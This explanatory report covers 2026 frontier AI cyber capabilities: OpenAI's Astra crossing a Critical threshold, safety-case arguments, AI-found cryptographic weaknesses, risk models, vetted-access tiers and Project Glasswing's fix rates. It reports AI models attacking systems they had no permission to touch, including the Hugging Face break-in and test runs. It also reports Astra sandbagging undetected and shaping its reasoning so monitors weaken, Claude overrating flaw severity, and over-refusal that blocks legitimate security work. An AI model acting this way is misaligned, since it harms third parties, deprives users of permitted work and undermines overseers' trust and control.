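| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predictions of difficulty were rough. An unsolved challenge is also hard to interpret because a real product, unlike a puzzle, might contain no flaw that anybody could find with the same effort.

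Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database and a modern mobile phone. It also found one in a common browser, though Irregular had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users would have. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its usual protections in place and strengthened. Astra was far better than its predecessor at breaking in but no better at evading detection, and AISI's ranges do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Detection may therefore still be a real obstacle for an attacker who uses such a model against a well-defended company.

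### OpenAI's decision about Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, end to end, when given only a broad goal. All earlier OpenAI models had stayed below this threshold. The company had treated its models as High, the level below, since February 2026.

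On 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although this was a weaker finding than that Astra had reached Critical capability, OpenAI acted on it immediately. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the model's test environments, encrypted its parameters and restricted access to them, and extended automatic monitoring to everything Astra did with tools.

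OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of a July test in which other OpenAI models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. It reports that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour surfacing. Staff should then stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, but a model that works faster than people can do a lot in an hour.

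By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. The strongest evidence came from expert-led tests. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system that together gave an ordinary user's account full control. These results go further than Irregular's, but the two teams used different targets, and the experts may have known better where the model should look.

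The evidence supports the first condition better than the second, because most of it concerns finding flaws and building exploits rather than inventing new kinds of attack. Even for the first condition, a browser and an operating system are a small sample of "many" critical systems. The threshold also specifies "without human intervention", but OpenAI says in its summary that Astra can find and exploit flaws "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step, which allows more human help. Still, the decision was sensible, because waiting for a demonstration on many more systems would have meant building many more attacks before strengthening the safeguards.

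OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning. It judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. These restrictions matter only while attackers can't download an equally capable model. AISI had found that open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by six to ten months. It later tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found a smaller gap.

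### A safety case that argues from inability

For most of the short history of AI safety testing, developers have reassured the public by showing that a model could not do something dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the safety case is a much older idea that the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain one from the start of a system's development until it is retired.

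Researchers at the UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out a detailed version for hacking. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, start from a broad claim and divide it until each part is specific enough to test:

1. The developer claims that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides attacks into conventional ones and novel ones that resemble nothing seen before.
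2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and examines the easiest. In the worked example, a technical person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. The developer chooses two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, and shows that success at them predicts success in reality.
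4. Experiments or expert estimates establish how well people at different levels do without the model. The threshold is the performance of the next level up, a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. The developer tests the model alone, with human oversight or in the hands of volunteers, and shows that the results stay below the threshold.
6. Finally, the developer shows that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the model did not deliberately underperform.

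The argument works because failure at an easy task usually implies failure at a harder one. If a model can't raise an amateur to the level of an apprentice, it is unlikely to help a spy agency. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or reasons a step in the argument might fail. A developer under commercial pressure may choose puzzles that its model happens to be bad at. A state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities and use it to train the model further than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for both ways in which real attackers might get more out of a model than the testers.

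Two of the template's assumptions have become harder to defend. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models were very unlikely to be able to underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This adversarial test is not evidence that Astra hid anything in ordinary tests, but it makes a low score less reassuring. A claim that a model lacks a capability can also go out of date quickly. In April, a developer could have pointed out that no model had finished Cooling Tower, but by May a newer version of an existing model had finished it.

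Once a model passes the tests, the argument stops at the fifth step. Passing removes the evidence that the model is safe, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous, since an undefended simulation is easier to attack than a real target. Mythos Preview solved most of AISI's expert puzzles, which are three levels above the amateur in the template's example. A developer could respond by choosing a more capable attacker and a harder test, and AISI is building ranges with active defences for this purpose. This only postpones the problem, because harder tests need more expert time and nobody can say in advance what a perfect score would be for finding zero-days in real products.

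The developer can instead make a different argument, and Goemans and colleagues mention two. In a control argument, the developer admits that the model could do harm and shows that existing safeguards prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer shows that the model will behave well even though it could do otherwise. OpenAI relied on both for Astra. The company used trained refusals, classifiers that screen conversations, and investigations of suspicious accounts to guard against malicious users. It relied mainly on training to prevent harmful actions by the model itself, and used monitoring as a second layer.

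These control arguments need continual upkeep. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent, which still leaves about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, which could make the monitors less reliable. A control argument fails if the monitor fails, whereas an inability argument would still hold, because a model that cannot attack anything is harmless whether or not anybody is watching.

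### Weaknesses that no document described

A flaw in a cryptographic method can affect every program that uses it, while a software flaw is a mistake in one program. Cryptography protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems that would take an attacker too long to solve. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The model spent about 60 hours on the HAWK research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

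Outsiders could check that work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anybody could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the secret keys. A method that only makes an attack faster is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but a human expert may still have to confirm that the theorem proved is the intended one.

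On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods now used to secure the internet. They made the discoveries independently, during tests of unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

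It is still unclear how severe the cryptographic weaknesses are. OpenAI and Anthropic named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the US government have explained whether the weaknesses break any system or only make it somewhat less secure than people thought. Officials have, however, confirmed that the problem exists. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes the US National Security Agency's warning that the discoveries affect some systems in current use, and a report that British officials had confirmed a previously undisclosed finding. It is also unclear how much of the work humans did. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models with the discovery, while the companies'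 statement credits researchers who were testing the models.

No data filter could have prevented this because, as far as anyone has disclosed, no document described the weaknesses. The models presumably relied on ordinary mathematics and published cryptography, which people also use to design secure systems. Removing all of that material from the training data would make a model bad at mathematics, and its remaining general skill might still be enough to find the weaknesses.

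After the discovery, however, the weakness became a specific dangerous fact that a few people know. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. This secrecy is useful, but only until somebody else finds the weakness. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could do the same with a similar model. The companies note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

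They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But a model that refuses to attack ciphers is less useful to the people who test them, and cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

Monitoring for harm after release, which Goemans and colleagues recommend for novel attacks, would be little help either. Someone who can decrypt copied messages doesn't need to access the victim's computer again, so monitors may have nothing to detect. The National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Switching to new cryptography would not protect the data they have already copied.

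The lasting fix is to replace the affected methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that readiness depends on agility, the ability to exchange one algorithm for another, rather than on faith in any particular algorithm. An organisation with that ability can respond to a weakness without knowing who found it or which model helped.

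## Turning test scores into estimates of cyberattack risk

An AI model's score on a hacking test is not enough to estimate how many more attacks will succeed next year or how much damage they will do, because that also depends on who gets hold of the model, what else an attack requires and how well the victims defend themselves. OpenAI could therefore establish that Astra had crossed a capability threshold without knowing how much risk that added, or how much of it the safeguards removed. Two teams have tried to link capabilities to risk. A team at Google DeepMind looks at how much money AI could save an attacker, and a team led by the non-profit SaferAI estimates yearly losses in dollars.

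### Pricing each phase of an attack

Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which has kept most criminals from carrying out the most sophisticated attacks. If AI greatly reduces the work in the slow phases, more people can carry out such attacks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at DeepMind (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, compare tracking this change to measuring inflation. Just as a statistics office tracks the price of a basket of ordinary purchases, they wanted to track the cost of a set of typical attacks.

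The researchers used records of real incidents and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to select seven types of attack, including phishing, malware, and denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it fails). They divided each attack into seven phases, following a scheme that the defence company Lockheed Martin devised.

To find the expensive phases, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what a Google specialist of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat 13 notorious attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017. The experts gave ranges for the working days and expenses in each phase, and the team priced labour at $500,000 a year. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

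| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 of 13 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Building the tools | 9 of 13 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivering them | 4 of 13 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 of 13 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installing a foothold | 2 of 13 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 of 13 | 6% | $17,300 |
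| Carrying out the final aim | 5 of 13 | 18% | $525,000 |

For an attack with these average shares, a model that built all the tools for free would cut the cost by 36 per cent. If it also studied the target for free, it would cut the cost by a little over half. But these figures are for professional attackers. An amateur who could not otherwise have built the tools might gain far more from the same model.

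The averages are also sensitive to outliers. Leaving out the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 lowers the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500. The team chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, so the cost shares may not fit the everyday phishing and website attacks in the basket.

The team then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The model solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded at 40 per cent of the tasks that involved avoiding detection, but only 6 per cent of those that involved exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was mainly letting attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They had proposed a "cost differential score" for each model, but instead reported success rates and a heatmap of potential savings, so turning a solved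 challenge into dollars saved still required judgement.

They advised defenders to pay more attention to evasion, which existing tests had neglected. About eighteen months later, Astra did far better on exploitation than on evasion in Irregular's tests, the reverse of Gemini's results. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, a defender who had prioritized threats by Gemini's success rates would have put exploitation last.

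### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

SaferAI's models go further along the pathway, to the damage itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success, much like the basic pathway formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general procedure:

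1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose test results that could indicate how much a model helps.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change as the test results improve.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible losses.

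For the fourth step, the team considered more than 20 benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. For the fifth step, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team gave these nine a scenario in which a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. The experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. They assumed that a model could solve one of these tasks but nothing harder, then estimated a quantity such as the number of attackers. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten quantities, each expert gave 50 sets of numbers. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

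Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so for the other eight the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A program then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times.

The best benchmark results in October 2025 were 55 per cent of tasks solved on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. At that level of capability, AI raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Expected losses were even higher if a model was assumed to solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. In the two ransomware scenarios, AI substantially raised the number of successful attacks on small companies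 but only modestly raised the number on large ones. This is some evidence against the fear that AI would let criminals move on to larger targets.

Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In the small-company scenario, where they could compare human experts with simulated ones, the humans expected a much larger rise in losses, in places more than ten times larger. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower.

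AI appeared to *reduce* losses from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools of 2025 would get in a skilled attacker's way, but part of the fall came from the arithmetic. For open-ended quantities, the team used a distribution whose average is:

**average = (lowest + 4 × likeliest + highest) / 6**

Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 2 to 100, which gives an average of about 24. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to 8–16, the average falls to 12. The calculation halves the quantity even though the expert thinks AI helps. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

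*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes that regulators and developers use Bayesian networks to set limits on risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the ones that feed into it. SaferAI's models already take this form, but the 2026 paper describes the use of Bayesian networks for AI risk as underexplored. Nobody appears to have checked either team's estimates against actual losses. This would be difficult because attackers hide their failures, victims often hide the attacks, and few records show whether AI played a part.

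### Attacks that nobody listed

A general skill has no definitive list of uses, so SaferAI's team had to choose which attacks to model. They favoured attacks that were already common and removed those they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. The figure of seven in nine is therefore very weak evidence of the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

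The multiplication also doesn't work for an attack that has never happened. If the number of attackers without AI is zero, no percentage increase will raise it, so an expert has to invent an absolute number instead. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say that entirely new threats would need another method. All nine scenarios also start with a human attacker, so none covers cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

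If DeepMind's basket stayed fixed, it would understate how far attackers' costs have fallen, because attackers will move towards whatever AI has made cheapest. Price statistics have the same problem, since shoppers buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper and a fixed basket doesn't reflect that change. The team plans to keep updating its basket, but updates come only after somebody has observed the new attacks.

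In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard the incomplete list of scenarios as the central limitation of current risk analysis, more serious than the difficulty of assigning probabilities. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios. This would lengthen the list, but nobody could tell when it was complete.

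### From a solved puzzle to a real break-in

No data connect a Cybench score to the number of ransomware gangs in the world, so the experts had to guess, and some guessed erratically. One estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however difficult the task was. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they might if they knew they were outliers. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some barely widened their ranges.

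The link between test scores and risk is weakest for amateur phishing, the scenario with the largest estimated increase. Phishing depends on persuasive writing and researching victims, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the simulated experts had to infer from hacking puzzles how well a model could write a deceptive email. The method also gives the same estimate for every model that solves all the tasks.

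Expert judgement is an established tool in safety work. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot of SaferAI's approach, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. But reactor specialists can check parts of their estimates against decades of records on pumps and valves. A larger panel would reduce the influence of any one unusual answer, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts for a broader survey of AI risks. But adding experts would not correct a mistake that most of them share. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of experts who overrate a danger because of a recent, well-publicised failure.

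Murray and colleagues reply that direct experiments cannot replace the guesses. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which elite state hackers spy on real targets with and without AI, and a trial of today's models would not show how much next year's models will help attackers.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

A model that reasons well will probably do well at most steps of an attack, and a poor one will struggle throughout. Multiplying the average chance of success at each step ignores this. Suppose an attack has five steps and the average chance of success at each is 0.5. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁵, or 0.031. But suppose half the models in use manage each step with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average at each step is still 0.5, yet the chance of completing the attack becomes:

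**(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 = 0.295**

That is more than nine times the independent figure. Nearly all the successes come from the strong models, which complete the attack 59 per cent of the time, while the weak ones complete it once in 100,000 attempts. Keeping the strong models away from attackers would therefore prevent almost every successful attack, which an analyst could not tell from the averages alone.

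Murray and colleagues ask for the chance of success at each step given success at the step before, rather than simply assuming that the steps are independent. In the example, an attacker who has completed one step probably has a strong model, so the chance of completing the next is 0.82. Using that figure for the last four steps gives 0.5 × 0.82⁴, or 0.226, which is much closer to the true value. The estimate is still too low because each further success makes it more likely that the attacker has a strong model, and the chance of completing the next step soon approaches 0.9. Looking back only one step gives the exact answer if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. This condition may not always hold, because the team allows the order of steps in the calculation to differ from the order in the attack.

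The benchmark score solves part of the problem if it shows whether a model is strong or weak, because the analyst can then use 0.59 or 0.00001 instead of the average. But it doesn't measure the victim's defences or whether the attacker has got around the model's safeguards, and either could affect several steps at once. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists copulas, statistical tools that describe how quantities vary together, as one remedy, but someone would still have to estimate how strongly the steps depend on one another.

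Disagreement among experts has the same effect. If one expert believes the chance is 0.9 at each of five steps and another believes it is 0.1, averaging their answers before multiplying gives 0.031. SaferAI's program avoids this by drawing all the values in each round from a single expert, which gives an average of 0.295.

### What rough estimates are good for

Supporters of these models think even poor numbers are better than none, because other people can find the mistakes in them. Murray and colleagues observe that a claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to disprove. If someone forecasts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, others know to review the forecast. The espionage result supports this view, since a number below the baseline led the team to the problem with the ranges. If an expert had written only that AI's effect on espionage was "limited",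 nobody would have had a reason to look further.

They also argue that rough models can rank risks, and so show where to put safeguards, even when the totals are unreliable. This works if the errors affect every scenario about equally, but ignoring dependence between steps distorts the estimates for long attacks more than for short ones. With the same mixture of strong and weak models, a two-step attack succeeds with probability 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the steps are independent. Assuming independence therefore understates the probability by a factor of 1.6 for the two-step attack and more than nine for the five-step one. If the five-step attack does three times as much damage, an analyst who assumes independence will rank the two-step attack as the greater risk, although the five-step attack's risk is more than twice as large.

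Insurers already work with uncertain estimates of this kind. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has required them for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Regulators in other industries go further and set numerical limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI risk estimate that may be off by a factor of ten could not support a limit that strict.

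*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a sensible compromise in which a company decides how much risk is acceptable and uses rough risk estimates to help choose its capability thresholds, but bases its decisions mainly on those thresholds, which it can test more reliably. The paper also warns that a hard limit on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Each risk model involves so many judgements that a company could do this without writing down any single number that was obviously wrong.

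### Predictions that an event could contradict

Scenarios can also be used without estimating totals. In a *pre-mortem*, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this method to cyber, biological and chemical attacks. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, and ends with two scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

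In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Stephen Casper defined a major event as a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over a billion dollars in damage. It is easy to check whether an event is that large. He expects it to involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

That expectation is harder to prove wrong than it sounds, because if terrorists used a closed model to kill 50 people, most observers would conclude afterwards that its safeguards had been poor. To test the expectation, someone would have to define good safeguards before the attack. Investigators would also have to establish that the attack was "AI-enabled", which means working out what the terrorists could have done without the model.

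A single event can disprove a prediction about how an attack will happen, but it can seldom disprove a probability. If an analyst puts the chance of a major attack next year at 1 per cent, a year without one proves almost nothing, and even an attack would not strictly contradict the estimate. The Belfer predictions concern how the first attack will happen, so a year without one does not test them. They also provide no check on the ordinary fraud and ransomware that make up most of SaferAI's scenarios.

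## Restricting cyber-capable models to vetted users

Developers have had no reliable estimate of the risk when deciding who may use their best hacking models. The simplest safeguard is to train a model to refuse the whole subject, but this works poorly for hacking because an attacker and a defender may type the same request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for a working exploit of a published flaw in common web software, which an engineer might need to check a repair. By default, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool that looks for vulnerable versions. For a user OpenAI had vetted, the same model wrote and tested the exploit.

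Another request was for an attack on a live server. GPT-5.5 refused it even for the vetted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, built a tool for the attack and tried it on a practice copy. The request didn't show who owned the server, so OpenAI had to rely on what it knew about the user.

Developers therefore check who users are, limit what they may use the model for, record what they do with it, and give the strongest models to defenders first. An attacker can also split harmful work into parts that each look innocent, which is another reason to monitor an account over time.

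### The cost of blocking the wrong request

If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a million requests include 100 malicious ones. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones would catch 95 of those 100 and flag 9,999 honest requests, or about 105 false alarms for each malicious request caught. Blocking everything it flags is worthwhile only if letting a malicious request through does, on average, more than about 105 times as much harm as blocking an honest one.

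A narrow topic in biology can easily meet that condition, because the possible harm is enormous and few people need the answer. The false-alarm rate can also be much lower, since most legitimate questions look nothing like the forbidden ones. If the classifier flagged only one legitimate request in 10,000, there would be about one false alarm for each correct one.

Legitimate exploit work is much harder to separate from malicious work. Security staff write exploits, take malware apart and break into their own employers' networks as part of the job, so a wrongly blocked user may be the person trying to fix the flaw. A harmful request that gets through is also likely to do less damage than an epidemic, although hacking has no later checkpoint like DNA synthesis screening. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most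 cyber work", and that the company is still trying to reduce false alarms in secure coding.

A second classifier as accurate as the first could recheck the flagged requests and leave about 1.1 false alarms for each true one, but only if the two made their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both read the same text. A useful second check needs different information, such as the user's identity. In the example, vetting that kept out 95 per cent of malicious requests would miss no more of them than the classifier does, and it wouldn't interrupt approved users. It would still exclude honest people who can't prove their credentials, and any attacker who got through would have a model that refuses fewer requests.

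OpenAI also tightens restrictions for some users. According to its safety overview, it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk.

The calculation treats every missed request as equally bad. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the proposal to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Including capability makes sense for a general skill, because one jailbreak might produce a textbook explanation of an attack and another a working zero-day exploit, and a simple count would score them the same.

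### Who gets access, and on what conditions

Anthropic took the more restrictive approach at first. In April 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to large launch partners and over 40 other organisations so they could fix important software before similar models spread. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

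In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Since then, it has released public models that block most cyber work and kept less restricted versions for vetted users. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) describes the latest pair, released in November. Fable 5.2 is available on all paid plans, and Mythos is its counterpart without its safeguards.

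OpenAI tried to reach more people from the start. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was shifting from restricting what its models could do to verifying who used them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to Trusted Access for Cyber. In August, it introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its own verification programme and created three tiers. The Korean news report *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) explains what each of Anthropic's tiers allows.

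| Tier | Permitted work |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, defensive access | Running security centres and analysing flaws, for companies, universities and public bodies |
| Anthropic, red-team access | Practice break-ins and attack tests, except work that could cause large-scale damage |
| Anthropic, special access | Testing the protection of power grids, aviation, telecoms, bank transfers and government networks |
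| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating incidents and checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced research on flaws, exploit development and authorised break-ins |

Existing Glasswing members moved to special access automatically, while Anthropic vets new applicants together with the US government.

OpenAI's tiers differ widely in how often their models comply with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. In a test reported in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers that screen requests to that model, but the figure rose only to 2 per cent because the model itself still refused. OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95 per cent. Its predecessor in the Red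 tier had completed 57.3 per cent, and researchers had complained about the refusals.

Approved users must verify their identity, sign legal statements about their work, stay within approved uses and accept monitoring. Since September, individuals in Daybreak have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. This helps prevent people from bypassing the vetting by stealing an approved account. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where specialists accept closer monitoring to use Claude without its filters.

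OpenAI sets even stricter conditions for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it released on 5 November 2026 and rates as Critical. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that only selected Red customers could use it at first, and that by default their programs must connect from approved networks. OpenAI planned to admit the rest of the Red tier over the following weeks.

Vetting users doesn't ensure that the model will stay within their instructions. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult task and access to easily hacked services that it has no permission to attack. Without added safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked them in 5.51 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 per cent, or about one in 1,400. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked them. Despite this large improvement, a firm that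 runs GPT-6 Cyber thousands of times would still need to limit which systems the model can reach.

### What defenders found and fixed

After a month, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These organisations were examining their own code and had staff who could fix it.

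Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. By 22 May, the figures for high- and critical-severity flaws were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
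| Patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive them directly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports from elsewhere.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Anthropic also pointed out that maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained.

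By September, that explanation was less convincing. Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 were in the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Depending on which count is used, 8 or 17 per cent of the roughly 2,500 findings that maintainers had received were fixed.

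Garrity also calculates that fewer than 1 per cent of all findings were fixed. That measure is probably too harsh, because many findings are minor and nobody has checked most of them. The total also appears to cover only Anthropic's open-source scans, not the partners' work on their own products. His evidence on severity is more damaging. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Exaggerated ratings make it harder for volunteers to decide which reports to read first.

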